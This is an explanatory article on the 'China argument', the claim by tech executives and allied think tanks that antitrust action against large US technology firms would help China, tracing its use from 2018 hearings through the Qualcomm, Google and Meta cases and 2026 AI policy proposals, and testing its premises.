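# The China argument against breaking up large US technology companies

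## What the argument claims and where it came from

The China argument is the claim that antitrust action against large US technology firms would weaken the United States against China. Executives of those firms have made it since 2018, in interviews and before Congress, and some legislators and think tanks have adopted it. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia who rejects the argument, named it in *Don’t Fall for Facebook’s ‘China Argument’*, a December 2018 New York Times column.

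An early version of the argument became public by accident. On April 10, 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook (now Meta), testified in the Senate about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested information from 87 million Facebook users. An Associated Press photographer photographed his notes during the hearing. They included a reply in case a senator asked about splitting up the company: US tech companies are a "key asset for America", and "break up strengthens Chinese companies", according to Bloomberg Law's *How Zuckerberg Planned to Rebut Questions About Facebook Breakup* (2018). Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether Facebook was a monopoly but did not press the point, according to the New York Times report *Mark Zuckerberg’s Own Data Disclosed After Senate Hearing*.

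Zuckerberg's spoken remarks about China that day concerned regulation more than breakups. He told senators that companies should get special consent for sensitive features such as face recognition, but that the rules must still let American firms innovate or they would fall behind Chinese competitors. Quartz's *Zuckerberg’s talking points* called this a slightly odd point for a privacy hearing. China had three billion-dollar face recognition companies and the United States had none, but Quartz attributed this largely to backing from the Chinese government, which uses the technology for surveillance.

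### The antitrust background

A US company can legally be big, or even a monopoly. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids *monopolisation*, which the Supreme Court defined in a 1966 case against the Grinnell Corporation as holding monopoly power in a definable market and having wilfully won or kept it, as opposed to growing through a better product, business skill or luck. So the owner of a search engine does not break this law merely because nearly everyone prefers its product, but may break it by shutting rivals out to keep that position. The Clayton Act of 1914 bars mergers that may substantially lessen competition. The government can challenge a merger years after the deal closed, which matters for Facebook because it bought Instagram and WhatsApp.

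For several decades courts and agencies have read these laws through the *consumer welfare standard*, which judges business conduct by its effect on consumers through price, output, quality and innovation. As a result, enforcers have difficulty going after a company for size or dominance unless they can show consumer harm or abuse of market power, according to The Jakarta Post (2020). The standard is hard for critics to use against firms whose main products are free. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, made a consumer welfare defence that did not involve China in a television interview on May 13, 2019. He said that there was "no basis in law" for breaking up the companies and that doing so would raise costs (PBS, *Eric Schmidt & Alan Eagle on Self-Regulation of Tech*, 2019).

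The standard does not include national security. A slowdown in innovation would count, but a gain for a foreign power would not in itself. The China argument therefore works mainly on people with more discretion than a court deciding whether a company broke the law: legislators writing new statutes, officials choosing which cases to bring and, later, judges choosing a remedy.

A *structural remedy*, or breakup, is a court order that makes a company sell or separate part of its business. A *behavioural remedy* changes how a company acts, for example by making it share data, but leaves the company whole. Proposals in circulation by 2020 included both kinds. *The National Security Case for Breaking Up Big Tech*, by the law professor Sitaraman (2020), lists structural proposals to unwind past mergers and to separate platforms from the businesses that operate on them, and behavioural rules against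 discriminating between a platform's users. The executives warned mostly against breakups.

### From social media to AI

Zuckerberg made the case at length in July 2018, when the technology site Recode asked whether he feared calls to break up Facebook. Axios' *Tech giants' new defense* (2018) reported his answer that the policy question was whether Americans wanted their companies exporting across the world, because the alternative was Chinese companies. Firstpost reprinted more of the interview, in which Zuckerberg said that if the country decided to "clip the wings" of its firms or make them smaller, others were able and willing to take their place, "and they do not share the values that we have". He doubted that Chinese companies would help the US government much with election interference or terrorism. He also said that Facebook's profit margin came from serving billions of people abroad,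 and that its US revenue alone would barely cover its costs.

In May 2019, two companies made the argument within days of each other. Elizabeth Warren, then running for president, had proposed a breakup that could make Facebook spin off Instagram and WhatsApp, and Chris Hughes, a Facebook co-founder, had just called for a breakup too. According to the Agence France-Presse report in Firstpost (2019), Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, replied on CNBC that a breakup would not address people's concerns, and that Americans also worried about the size and power of Chinese companies, which "are not going to be broken up". Schmidt then told the Daily Telegraph that breakups would raise prices and, as Fox News (2019) reported, that "regulatory bias" in the United States and Europe could favour Chinese firms. IBC, a broadcasting trade publication, cited his example of payments and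 financial services, where he thought strict Western rules had given Chinese companies a large advantage.

That autumn Zuckerberg used the argument twice more. At Georgetown University in October, he said that six of the world's top ten internet platforms were now Chinese, whereas a decade earlier almost all had been American, and that if another country's platforms set the rules, its values would define public debate. Days later he was due to tell Congress that if it blocked Libra, a digital currency project led by Facebook, companies in China would take the opportunity. Pressman and Chandler (2019), in *Why Facebook Is Suddenly So Worried About China*, described this as playing the China card again. Libra had nothing to do with a breakup, so the same reasoning could evidently be used against other kinds of government action.

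Nearly all of this concerned social media, payments and values, but a version about AI existed alongside it. Zuckerberg's remark on face recognition is a small early example. In January 2020, Sitaraman already treated the two versions as separate claims. One is that the United States and China are in an AI arms race and that the big firms are needed to win it. The other is that Chinese platforms will dominate world markets if American ones shrink. Sitaraman linked Schmidt with the arms race claim, and Zuckerberg and Sandberg with the claim about Chinese platforms.

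The emphasis shifted in the summer of 2020. On July 29 the chief executives of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google testified before the House antitrust subcommittee (House Judiciary Committee, *Online Platforms and Market Power, Part 6*, 2020). A preview in Fortune (2020) predicted they would argue in part that they needed their size to fend off Chinese competition. In *Testimony of Mark Zuckerberg*, Zuckerberg (2020) made the older argument that China was building an internet on "very different ideas" and exporting it. AI appears there only in passing, among technologies and tools that Facebook had helped develop. But Sundar Pichai of Google told the subcommittee that his engineers were helping America stay a global leader in AI, self-driving cars and quantum computing (quoted in Defense One, *Busting Up Big Tech is Popular*).

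A month later, at an online event on national AI strategy, Representative Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, said he did not believe that breaking up great American companies was the way to "out-compete China". Schmidt agreed, according to Vanian's *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt warns of China’s “high-tech authoritarianism”* (2020). In an interview for Axios' *Eric Schmidt's China alarm* (2022), Schmidt called antitrust "a domestic issue" and said the real issue was to compete against China and win, in fields ranging from semiconductors and AI to biotech.

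### Four premises

In its AI form the argument needs four things to be true.

1. Strength in AI needs resources that only a few very large firms hold.
2. Antitrust remedies would destroy or degrade those resources.
3. Chinese firms, which their own state will not restrain, would take the lost ground.
4. The firms' strength serves the United States, and losing it would cost more than competition would bring.

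The resources in premise 1 are mostly data and *compute*, meaning the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. Defense One argued in 2020 that Google's computing power and its store of YouTube video were vital to the development of deep learning, and that nobody could replicate such capacity at a smaller scale. In the older version of the argument, about social media, the resources are a worldwide user base and the revenue from it. Schmidt's own position is in slight tension with premise 1. At the event with Hurd, he asked for more federal research money because, he said, AI research without an immediate payoff cost more than any company could supply, including Google. If he is right, large firms would not provide some of what the country needs, whether or not they were broken up.

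Judging premise 2 requires knowing which remedy is proposed. *The American Antitrust Breakup of Facebook and the Dangers of China’s WeChat*, an article in a Georgetown University journal, considers a proposal to separate the big firms from their advertising exchanges, which it equates with 98 percent of Facebook's revenue. It argues that without that money Facebook would probably have to leave many countries, and that WeChat, the Chinese messaging and payments app, would take over in Southeast Asia, reducing free expression there. This argument would fail at its first step if Facebook only had to sell Instagram and WhatsApp. The anti-monopoly group Open Markets Institute pointed out in *Why Monopolies Abroad Don’t Justify Monopolies at Home* (2019) that people could keep using both services after a sale. Sitaraman adds that Facebook would still have billions of users of its own.

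Sandberg's remark about Chinese companies states premise 3. It combines two predictions, that Beijing will leave its large firms alone and that those firms can win customers abroad. Beijing's later treatment of the firms puts the first in doubt. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, doubted the second in 2018. He told Axios that Chinese companies faced "significant obstacles" in the global market, which Axios attributed to a lack of trust that they would keep customers' data from their government. A year later, BuzzFeed News reported that TikTok, which belongs to the Chinese company ByteDance, was the most downloaded app in the world. TikTok's success counts against Lewis's view, but it is also a difficulty for Zuckerberg's argument, because keeping Facebook whole, with Instagram, had not kept the Chinese rival out.

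Premise 4 is a comparison, and the executives have argued only one side of it. When members questioned Google's loyalty to the United States, Pichai described its growing work with the Defense Department. Sitaraman replies that many of the large firms have ties to China. By his account, Google had announced an AI centre in Beijing, Microsoft had built a version of Windows for the Chinese government, and Apple had moved its Chinese iCloud service, including the encryption keys, into the country. Facebook was the exception only because China kept blocking it. The comparison also has to include whatever competition would add. David Segal of Demand Progress, a left-leaning advocacy group, told Defense One about "kill zones", areas so close to a giant's products that investors will not fund a start-up there. If these are common, the country also loses some innovation by leaving the giants alone.

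The conclusion needs all four premises. Someone who thought each was 80 percent likely and independent of the others should put the chance that all four hold at about 41 percent (0.8⁴). The premises are not fully independent, and nobody has good estimates of their probabilities, so the figure only illustrates how quickly moderate doubts add up.

### The strong and the weak version

How much those doubts matter depends on what the argument is supposed to establish. The strong version concludes that the United States should not break these companies up. Hurd's remark suggests this conclusion, as does a comment by Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. He told Defense One in 2020 that breakups would undercut American innovation just as Chinese companies were growing more dominant. ITIF's *America Needs Big Tech to Beat Big China*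 (2024) went further. It was a reply to Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, and it denied her claim that earlier actions against leading technology companies spurred innovation.

The weak version of the argument is only that policymakers should weigh national security before acting. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who has often criticised the companies, told Axios in 2018 that breaking them up was worth debating, but that Chinese firms might simply replace them, so "we should tread softly". Jon Bateman developed the idea in an October 2019 article for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. He wanted the antitrust debate to address the security risks both of breaking up the firms and of keeping them intact. His example was JEDI, a global military cloud the Pentagon was planning, for which it had found only two eligible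 bidders, Amazon and Microsoft.

Somebody can hold the weak version and still favour a particular breakup. The weak version is much easier to defend because it requires only a real chance of serious harm, not that all four premises be probable. The problem arises when people use evidence for the weak version to support the strong one. JEDI, for example, is a good reason to think hard before splitting Amazon's cloud business, but it has no bearing on whether Facebook should own Instagram. Mieke Eoyang of the think tank Third Way told Defense One after the 2020 hearing that the companies have different business models, so breaking up each would have different consequences.

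The argument's loudest proponents stood to gain from it. Zuckerberg controlled the company that Warren wanted to break up, and in July 2019 he rallied his staff against her and other critics in meetings whose recordings leaked (Newton, 2019, *Read the full transcript of Mark Zuckerberg's leaked internal Facebook meetings*). Schmidt held a large stake in Google's parent company, Alphabet. BuzzFeed News noted that Zuckerberg took up the theme only after Facebook had failed to enter the Chinese market and had begun to face pressure from regulators.

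All of that is a reason not to take the executives' word for anything, but it does not make the argument wrong. BuzzFeed News called Zuckerberg opportunistic but also said he was correct about how vulnerable the American model of free speech was abroad. Warner, who had no company to protect, shared the worry. The argument's premises, such as that AI needs firms of this size or that a given court order would damage what they have built, are true or false regardless of who states them, so each needs to be tested separately.

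## How the argument has been used in Congress, lobbying and the courts

Two Supreme Court decisions make the China argument hard to use when a court is deciding whether a company broke the antitrust laws. Philadelphia National Bank defended a merger partly by arguing that the city needed a bigger bank to attract business. The Court held in 1963 that wider social or economic benefits could not save a merger that harmed competition, because Congress had already chosen to protect competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. In 1978 the Court refused to consider whether this was true and said the argument should be made to Congress. Neither case concerned national security, but the reasoning seems to cover it.

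Courts have come closest to testing the argument directly in cases about mergers between defence contractors. When the government asks a judge to halt a merger before trial, the judge considers the public interest as well as the effect on competition, so the companies can raise national security. McLaughlin (2024), in *National Security and Competition*, found several cases in which judges thought the security claims too speculative to outweigh the harm to competition. In 1989 a judge blocked a merger involving Imo Industries despite accepting that it might serve the national defence. McLaughlin thinks real conflicts are rare, because a merger that raises prices or lowers quality for the military usually harms security too. He advises companies to restate their security claims as claims about price, output and quality.

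The OECD's *National Security Considerations in Competition Enforcement* (2026), a background note for competition officials from its member countries, makes a similar distinction. Competition authorities can assess dependence on one supplier or a loss of innovation, even when someone calls these security problems, but should leave geopolitical forecasts and preferences for domestic owners to governments. So a company can argue in court that its conduct funds research, if it has evidence, but it can't defend that conduct by saying that a ruling against it would help China.

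Officials who choose which cases to bring have much more freedom. During the Second World War the Justice Department dropped or postponed cases against Standard Oil, DuPont, General Electric and Alcoa, citing national security (Laskai and Foster, 2024). After the Suez Crisis the Eisenhower administration halted its investigations into Western oil companies. In 2006 Boeing and Lockheed Martin wanted to combine their rocket launch businesses, although they were the only two firms offering medium-to-heavy launches to the government. The Defense Department supported the deal, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) cleared it with conditions. The OECD notes that the FTC would have struggled to fight the deal in court without the department's support.

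Companies have used the China argument on such officials, on judges choosing remedies and on Congress.

### The Qualcomm case

The FTC sued the chip designer Qualcomm in 2017, alleging that the company had used its patent licensing and chip supply practices to monopolise markets for modem chips, which connect phones to mobile networks. After the trial in 2019, the Justice Department, which was not a party, filed a statement asking the judge to hold a separate hearing on remedies if she found against Qualcomm. She found against the company and, without holding that hearing, ordered it to change its licensing practices worldwide.

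Qualcomm appealed and asked the appeals court to suspend the order until the appeal was over. The Justice Department supported the request with declarations from the Defense and Energy Departments that weakening Qualcomm in 5G research and standard setting could harm national security. This put the two federal antitrust agencies on opposite sides of the case. The court suspended the order and remarked that it was unusual for the government to be divided over a judgment and its effect on the public interest.

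The Justice Department later called national security a public interest of "the highest order" and argued that the judge should have considered it before issuing her order. The FTC replied that national security had no place in antitrust analysis. It said that if the country needed Qualcomm to be profitable, the government should help the company in some way other than letting it violate the Sherman Act.

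In August 2020 the appeals court reversed the judgment on conventional antitrust grounds rather than security grounds, according to the OECD. One was that the FTC had not adequately shown that Qualcomm's practices impaired its rivals' opportunities. At most, the security argument helped Qualcomm keep its licensing terms during the appeal, when the order was stayed. The order was a behavioural remedy, so this case, like Libra, did not involve a breakup.

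### The campaign against the platform bills

In early 2022 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved two bills with votes from both parties. Neither bill would have broken up a company. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have stopped the largest platforms from favouring their own products over competitors' products on the same platform. The Open App Markets Act would have made Apple and Google allow rival app stores on their phones and let users install apps without using an app store.

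Dozens of former national security officials opposed antitrust legislation in open letters, op-eds and speeches. *Big Tech's National Security Red Herring* (Ellis and Frederick, 2022), a rebuttal for the conservative Heritage Foundation, describes two of their arguments. The first was the general China argument, that the bills would stop American companies from serving as national champions (firms whose success the state protects for the nation's sake) and that Chinese giants would dominate. The second was about cybersecurity. If platforms had to work with outside products and give competitors equal access, hostile states could use the openings to steal data and spread misinformation.

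Twelve former officials signed a letter making the China argument in September 2021, when the House was considering a package of antitrust bills. Politico reported that all of them had ties to the large technology companies. Meta funded the American Edge Project, which campaigned against the bills on similar grounds.

Ellis and Frederick's better points come from the text of the bills. A platform could still have tightened its security, as long as it applied the same rules to its own products as to everyone else's. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act did not protect companies controlled by the Chinese government or another foreign adversary, and it did not require platforms to share data with firms that the US government had sanctioned or judged a security risk. Ellis and Frederick concede that courts and agencies would have had to refine these exceptions. A private company such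 as ByteDance, for instance, could have disputed whether Beijing controlled it.

The companies had a stronger case on app stores, because a phone that accepts software from anywhere is harder to protect. But Apple already let Mac owners install software from outside its store and still advertised the Mac as secure. Ellis and Frederick write that Apple's control of the iPhone store had not kept out apps with Chinese surveillance tools, and cite apps that athletes had to download for the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics. They add that Apple used the same control to block Chinese users from downloading VPNs, which can get around censorship.

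Heritage, a conservative think tank, also accuses the companies in its report of "totalitarian behavior" that threatens free speech, and lists their dealings with China as evidence against them. Still, it reached much the same conclusion about the China argument as Sitaraman and the Open Markets Institute, who come from the other side of American politics. The Biden administration supported the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, but the full Senate never voted on either bill. The companies had raised many other objections, so it is hard to say how much the China argument contributed to that outcome.

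### AI lobbying since 2023

By 2024, analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) supported the argument. CSIS's *The Wrath of Khan*, a column whose title plays on the name of the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, presented a new report on US policies that seemed at odds with national security goals. One of its authors, James Lewis, had doubted in 2018 that Chinese companies would do well abroad. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta, ran a campaign site called Don't Break What Works. The site's *FTC, DOJ Antitrust Enforcers Must Not Jeopardize Consumers' Welfare*, by CCIA, cites a CSIS report as evidence that the two agencies had targeted an innovative sector to China's benefit.

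Most lobbying about an AI race with China had nothing to do with antitrust, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* documents. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful AI models, would let China take the lead. In 2025 the American Edge Project ran advertisements about the race, and its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state AI laws would help China. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments to the Trump administration on a planned AI strategy. It used the rivalry to support every proposal, including faster construction of data centres and looser copyright rules for training data.

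*America's AI Action Plan*, the strategy published in July 2025, opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Much of it is about removing regulatory barriers, and one item affects antitrust directly. That item calls for a review of every FTC investigation begun under the previous administration, to ensure that none advances legal theories that unduly burden AI innovation. It also calls for a review of the FTC's existing orders, to change or end any that unduly burden AI innovation. The item is broader than the China argument because the FTC also enforces consumer protection law, but it gave companies under an FTC order a new reason to describe that order as a burden on AI.

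Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." In the dispute over selling advanced chips to China, for example, Anthropic and Nvidia both invoked the race with China to support opposing policies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted tighter export controls so that China would not be first to build powerful AI. Nvidia, which sells the chips, called the controls misguided and said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. The two positions would have had opposite effects on Nvidia's sales. Accepting that there is a race therefore doesn't settle most policy questions, including whether one company should own both a search engine and a browser.

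### The Google and Meta rulings

The argument arose in Washington after Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The Justice Department wanted him to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Early in 2025 Google's representatives met department officials and urged them to back away from a breakup, citing national security, Bloomberg reported that March. Days later the department filed a revised proposal that still included the sale of Chrome. It replaced a demand that Google sell its stakes in AI companies with a request for advance notice of new AI investments, but its stated reason was the risk of unintended consequences in a fast-changing field.

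On the eve of the hearings on remedies in April 2025, Lee-Anne Mulholland, Google's vice president for regulatory affairs, wrote in a blog post that the Justice Department's proposals would hold back American innovation during a fierce race with China for technological leadership. Gail Slater, who then led the department's antitrust division, took the opposite view, saying that Google would control much of the internet, including new technologies such as AI, for another decade unless the court acted.

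Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome in September 2025. He held that the department had overreached, because Google had not used Chrome to impose the restraints he had found illegal. He banned exclusive distribution contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with rivals. He also gave weight to generative AI, because chatbots had become a competitive threat to search since the case began, but this reasoning about competition did not depend on whether any of the chatbots were Chinese.

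Narrower security concerns did come up. The Justice Department's proposal would have shared data only with rivals that posed no risk to national security, and Mehta considered whether the remedies might create cybersecurity weaknesses or expose Americans' sensitive data. These concerns affect how a court designs an order and who may receive the data, but they give no reason to think that a smaller Google would lose an AI race.

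The second Google case concerned the technology that sells and places advertisements on other companies' websites. Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised parts of this business, and the department wanted her to make Google sell some of it. According to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026), the department warned that if Google stayed whole, it could manipulate its algorithms in ways too difficult to detect. Google answered that a breakup would be unduly harsh and that its advertising exchange, which handles 55 million requests a second, had to keep working.

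On September 2, 2026, Brinkema refused to order a sale. Her full opinion became public two weeks later, and TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* reports that she found a forced sale "neither realistic nor needed". She instead ordered Google to make its products work with competing technology, give publishers more data about its auctions and appoint an internal monitor. She also cited AI, writing that it had not yet changed advertising technology as much as search, but that "imminent industry disruptions caused by AI" could overtake a long effort to dismantle the business.

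Neither Google ruling can be credited to the China argument. In *National Security Cannot Be an Afterthought in Antitrust Enforcement*, Matt Pearl (2026), who directs the Strategic Technologies Program at CSIS, complains that the rivalry with China was not weighed in either case. He would have had every reason to point it out if either judge had done so.

Meta's victory had even less to do with security, although a Chinese-owned company was central to it. The FTC had sued to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, which required it to prove that Meta held a monopoly. It defined the market narrowly, as apps for keeping up with friends and family, which left TikTok out. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that TikTok and YouTube did compete with Meta's apps and that, with them included, the FTC had not proved a monopoly. Part of the evidence, the OECD notes, was that people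 spent more time on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube when TikTok became unavailable. This is ordinary market definition, and TikTok would have helped Meta just as much if its owner had not been Chinese.

### The November 2026 proposals

Pearl sees a gap in the law and proposes that national security officials make an assessment before the government commits itself to enforcement. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) summarised the plan in detail in *谷歌反垄断案背后* (2026). The plan would apply to foundational technologies such as AI, semiconductors and data centres. Antitrust officials would analyse competition as they do now, and security officials would separately assess whether the case or a particular remedy would create a security risk. The government would then use both analyses to decide whether to proceed, when, and what remedy to seek. Pearl does not want to exempt the companies, and he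 does not think that either a concentrated or a fragmented market is good for security in itself.

He bases his case for the assessment on scale. These industries have high fixed costs, long product cycles and worldwide technical standards, so a company that loses foreign customers to a Chinese rival may never get them back. He adds that China's home market is larger than America's in many product categories, so American firms need customers abroad to keep up.

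The most useful part of the plan is that a company could no longer invoke China without naming the capability or infrastructure at risk and explaining how the government's action would cause the loss. Security officials would check the claim independently. Google's blog post of April 2025 would not have met this standard. A company might meet it by showing, for example, that a named research group depended on revenue from the business the company had to sell, and that nobody else would pay for the work.

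虎嗅网 observes that the plan does not settle who decides when the two analyses conflict, which is what went wrong in the Qualcomm case. It also points out that almost any enforcement action could lead to a claim of strategic loss, and that Pearl does not explain how a large market share turns into strategic capability. Another difficulty is that the company would hold most of the relevant information, and the officials checking its claims might come from departments that buy its services.

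Officials would also apparently assess only whether enforcement creates a security risk, not whether leaving the company alone creates one, although Bateman had called for both questions in 2019. The assessment would not have changed the outcome of the ruling that prompted the article, since Brinkema had already refused the breakup.

A second CSIS proposal, Surnow's *National Security and Competition Policy* (2026), followed on November 23. It recommends a two-test standard for assessing an antitrust action's security implications and whether going beyond the consumer welfare standard is justified. This is more ambitious than Pearl's assessment, which would inform choices that officials already make. Courts apply the consumer welfare standard, so an agency that went beyond it would risk losing in court unless Congress changed the law. Going beyond the standard could also hurt the companies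 it might seem to protect, because a government free to consider security could treat dependence on one cloud provider as a reason to break that provider up.

Some defenders of the existing consumer welfare standard think rivalry with China is a reason to keep it. Truth on the Market's *How China Accidentally Made Consumer Welfare Cool Again* (2026) argues that the rivalry has made innovation and economic performance matters of national strategy, and that the standard already protects both. If that is right, a company with good evidence that a remedy would damage its research can present that evidence under the current rules and does not need a separate security test.

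### The request for permission to slow down

In 2026 AI companies also asked for an antitrust exemption so that they could coordinate a slowdown in AI development. Cullen O'Keefe, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, had already noted in a study of antitrust and national security that cooperation between AI firms on safety might raise antitrust questions. An agreement to delay new models could look much like an agreement between competitors to limit output, which is among the most serious violations of competition law. The OECD says a security purpose does not excuse such violations. The professional engineers' case would be an unfavorable precedent, because the engineers also argued that competition was endangering the public.

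Two existing laws could give AI companies some protection from antitrust claims if they agreed to do less research. Under the Defense Production Act, companies can make voluntary agreements after the president finds a direct threat to the national defence or to preparedness for it. The Justice Department reviews each agreement in consultation with the FTC, and companies that follow the agreement gain a limited defence against federal and state antitrust claims. Shipping companies use such an agreement to coordinate transport for the military. The defence does not cover foreign antitrust law, so AI companies that sell in Europe could still face a case there. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives limited protection to joint research and production ventures, so it is poorly suited to an agreement to do less research. Congress would need to pass a new law to create a clear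 exemption.

The request is also hard to reconcile with the China argument. If any loss of speed gives China the lead, a joint slowdown would too, unless Chinese developers also slowed down. A company can consistently think that the dangers of AI justify giving up some of the lead, but it then accepts that the lead can be traded for other benefits. Supporters of antitrust enforcement ask for the same kind of trade when they say that competition is worth some risk.

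## Does strength in AI depend on companies of this size?

Training and running the most capable AI models costs more than most companies can pay. In 2025 Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $61.1 billion on research and development and another $91.4 billion on capital projects, mostly data centres and the equipment in them, according to Alphabet's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026). It could afford this because it had $402.8 billion in revenue, more than half of it from search.

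Robert Atkinson of ITIF argues that the United States can pay for research on this scale only through the profits of large companies. In its 2024 reply to Khan, ITIF said that Chinese firms have state funding, while the federal debt prevents the United States from matching it with subsidies. ITIF treated the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidised semiconductor production, as a one-off. In 2021 Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple together spent more on research and development than the top 81 Chinese-owned firms combined. This comparison does not show whether Amazon, if split in two, would spend less in total than it does now.

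Bateman (2019), in *The Antitrust Threat to National Security*, was more concerned with defence. The two companies that qualified for the JEDI military cloud had a combined market value of $1.9 trillion. He thought their size mattered because the Pentagon needed hardened data centres around the world, linked by undersea cables. He also thought size helped intelligence gathering. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act compels American companies to hand over data on suspected foreign agents, and services that are popular worldwide attract some of those agents. Smaller American sites would lose users to Chinese firms such as Alibaba, which can ignore the act, and each site would hold less data on what a suspect did online.

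The Pentagon cancelled its JEDI cloud computing contract in 2021 and the next year divided the replacement among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. So it didn't have to rely on just one supplier, although all four companies are very large.

### Technical and legal scale

Matt Stoller, who writes an anti-monopoly newsletter, answered Bateman within a day in *National Security Is the Last Resort of Monopoly Scoundrels*. He accused Bateman of confusing the size of an operation with the size of the corporation that owns it. A cloud business needs enormous data centres, but it doesn't need to share an owner with a retailer. Stoller also pointed out that the CIA, which had relied on Amazon's cloud, was trying to move to several providers.

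A few months later Stoller debated Atkinson at an event that Senator Marco Rubio's staff organised in Congress. *National Champs or National Chumps*, which gives Stoller's remarks, calls the two kinds of size *technical scale* and *legal scale*. His example was General Motors in the early 1990s. Honda was about a third of GM's size, but its average Japanese plant made 650,000 vehicles a year, against 206,000 at the average GM plant, and GM's plants were about 40 percent less productive. GM's case shows that a company can have more legal scale than a rival, here Honda, but less technical scale, though one comparison from the car industry cannot settle anything about AI.

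Stoller concedes that some elements of Amazon or Microsoft "should technically stay together". Bateman's point about intelligence describes one such combination, since analysts learn more from a company that can follow a person across many services. Google is a better example in AI, because it designs its own AI chips, runs the data centres that house them and develops its Gemini models. On Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), Pichai said that the company had cut the unit cost of serving Gemini by 78 percent during 2025 by improving its models and making better use of its machines. Separating the people who build the models from the people who run the machines could well slow that kind of work. An advertising exchange, by contrast, seems to contribute only money to it.

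Stoller's distinction is weakest on funding, because a corporation with one very profitable business can pay for another that loses money for years without having to persuade outside investors. Stoller doubts that big companies use this freedom well. He recalls that the head of Western Union, the telegraph giant, dismissed the telephone as an "electrical toy", and that the company entered the telephone business only after Alexander Graham Bell's firm began taking market share from its other products.

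### When competition makes companies innovate

Economists have a general explanation for why a rich company might not innovate. A company gains from an innovation only the difference between its profit with the innovation and its profit without it, so one that already earns high profits may have little reason to innovate, even though it has the means.

Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year from search and could offer a chatbot at a cost of $3 billion a year. If it has no rivals, people will mostly use the chatbot in place of the company's own search engine, so profit before the chatbot's cost will rise only to $11 billion. The company would spend $3 billion to gain $1 billion, so it doesn't launch the chatbot. Now suppose a rival is about to launch one. The company's profit, again before the chatbot's cost, will fall to $4 billion without a chatbot but only to $9 billion with one. The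 $5 billion gain exceeds the cost, so the company launches. Finally, suppose there are ten rivals, all able to copy a new product within weeks. On the same basis, the company will earn $1 billion without a chatbot and $2 billion with one, so it doesn't launch.

Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, based their 1992 model of growth on the idea that companies innovate to win a temporary monopoly. In a 2005 study of British companies, they and three co-authors also considered the motive of escaping rivals. They found that more competition raised innovation until competition reached a middling level, then lowered it.

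In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) use this theory to defend some market power in AI. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. They argue that AI is not one, though it looks like one because training a leading model is very expensive and answering one more question is cheap. Each further step in ability takes a much larger increase in computing power, while better algorithms keep lowering the cost of matching existing models. About six months after the leader releases a model, other developers can therefore offer one about as good for a fraction of the price. The leader earns high profits only briefly and then has to innovate again. They think this may be close to the ideal amount of competition, and that even if AI is a natural monopoly, the best policy might be to do nothing for now.

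This supports the China argument less than it might seem to. Goldstein and Salib discuss only the market for general-purpose AI models, and they say that the markets for chips and cloud computing look more concentrated. The policy they most oppose is regulating AI companies like utilities, with the government controlling price and quality. They do not object in principle to measures that increase competition. A case for letting AI developers profit from new models also does not justify a monopoly in search, which was profitable long before Gemini existed. Fast followers also weaken premise 1, because a country could stay within months of the frontier without companies of Google's size. China can do this too, which is a problem for the United States.

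### DeepSeek and the start-ups

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones and reportedly cost a fraction as much. Both sides of the antitrust debate took its release as confirmation of their own position.

Khan's *Stop Worshiping the American Tech Giants* (2025) called DeepSeek a "canary in the coal mine". American companies had more cash, more computing power and better chips, but Khan argued that they had become vulnerable because they had kept their position by buying rivals and shutting out competitors. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and Khan wrote that it was largely underused until some of them left to join or found other companies. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, made a similar case in Brookings' *DeepSeek is not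 a good reason* (2025). He cited a Wall Street Journal report that Google had built a chatbot more than two years before ChatGPT appeared but held it back. One theory was that the chatbot threatened Google's search business, which would make Google a real example of the company with no rivals described above. Wheeler added that Beijing had favoured Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba with subsidies, but that DeepSeek came out of a hedge fund.

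Mark Jamison, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, drew the opposite lesson in *DeepSeek's Direct Challenge to Antitrust Orthodoxy* (2025). He argued that the antitrust cases assume newcomers cannot afford the data and computing power they need, and that DeepSeek had just found a way round both. ITIF's *Why Is the FTC Working With Temu While China Advances in AI?* pointed to competition at home, arguing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft were investing heavily because they feared one another, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that newcomers could succeed.

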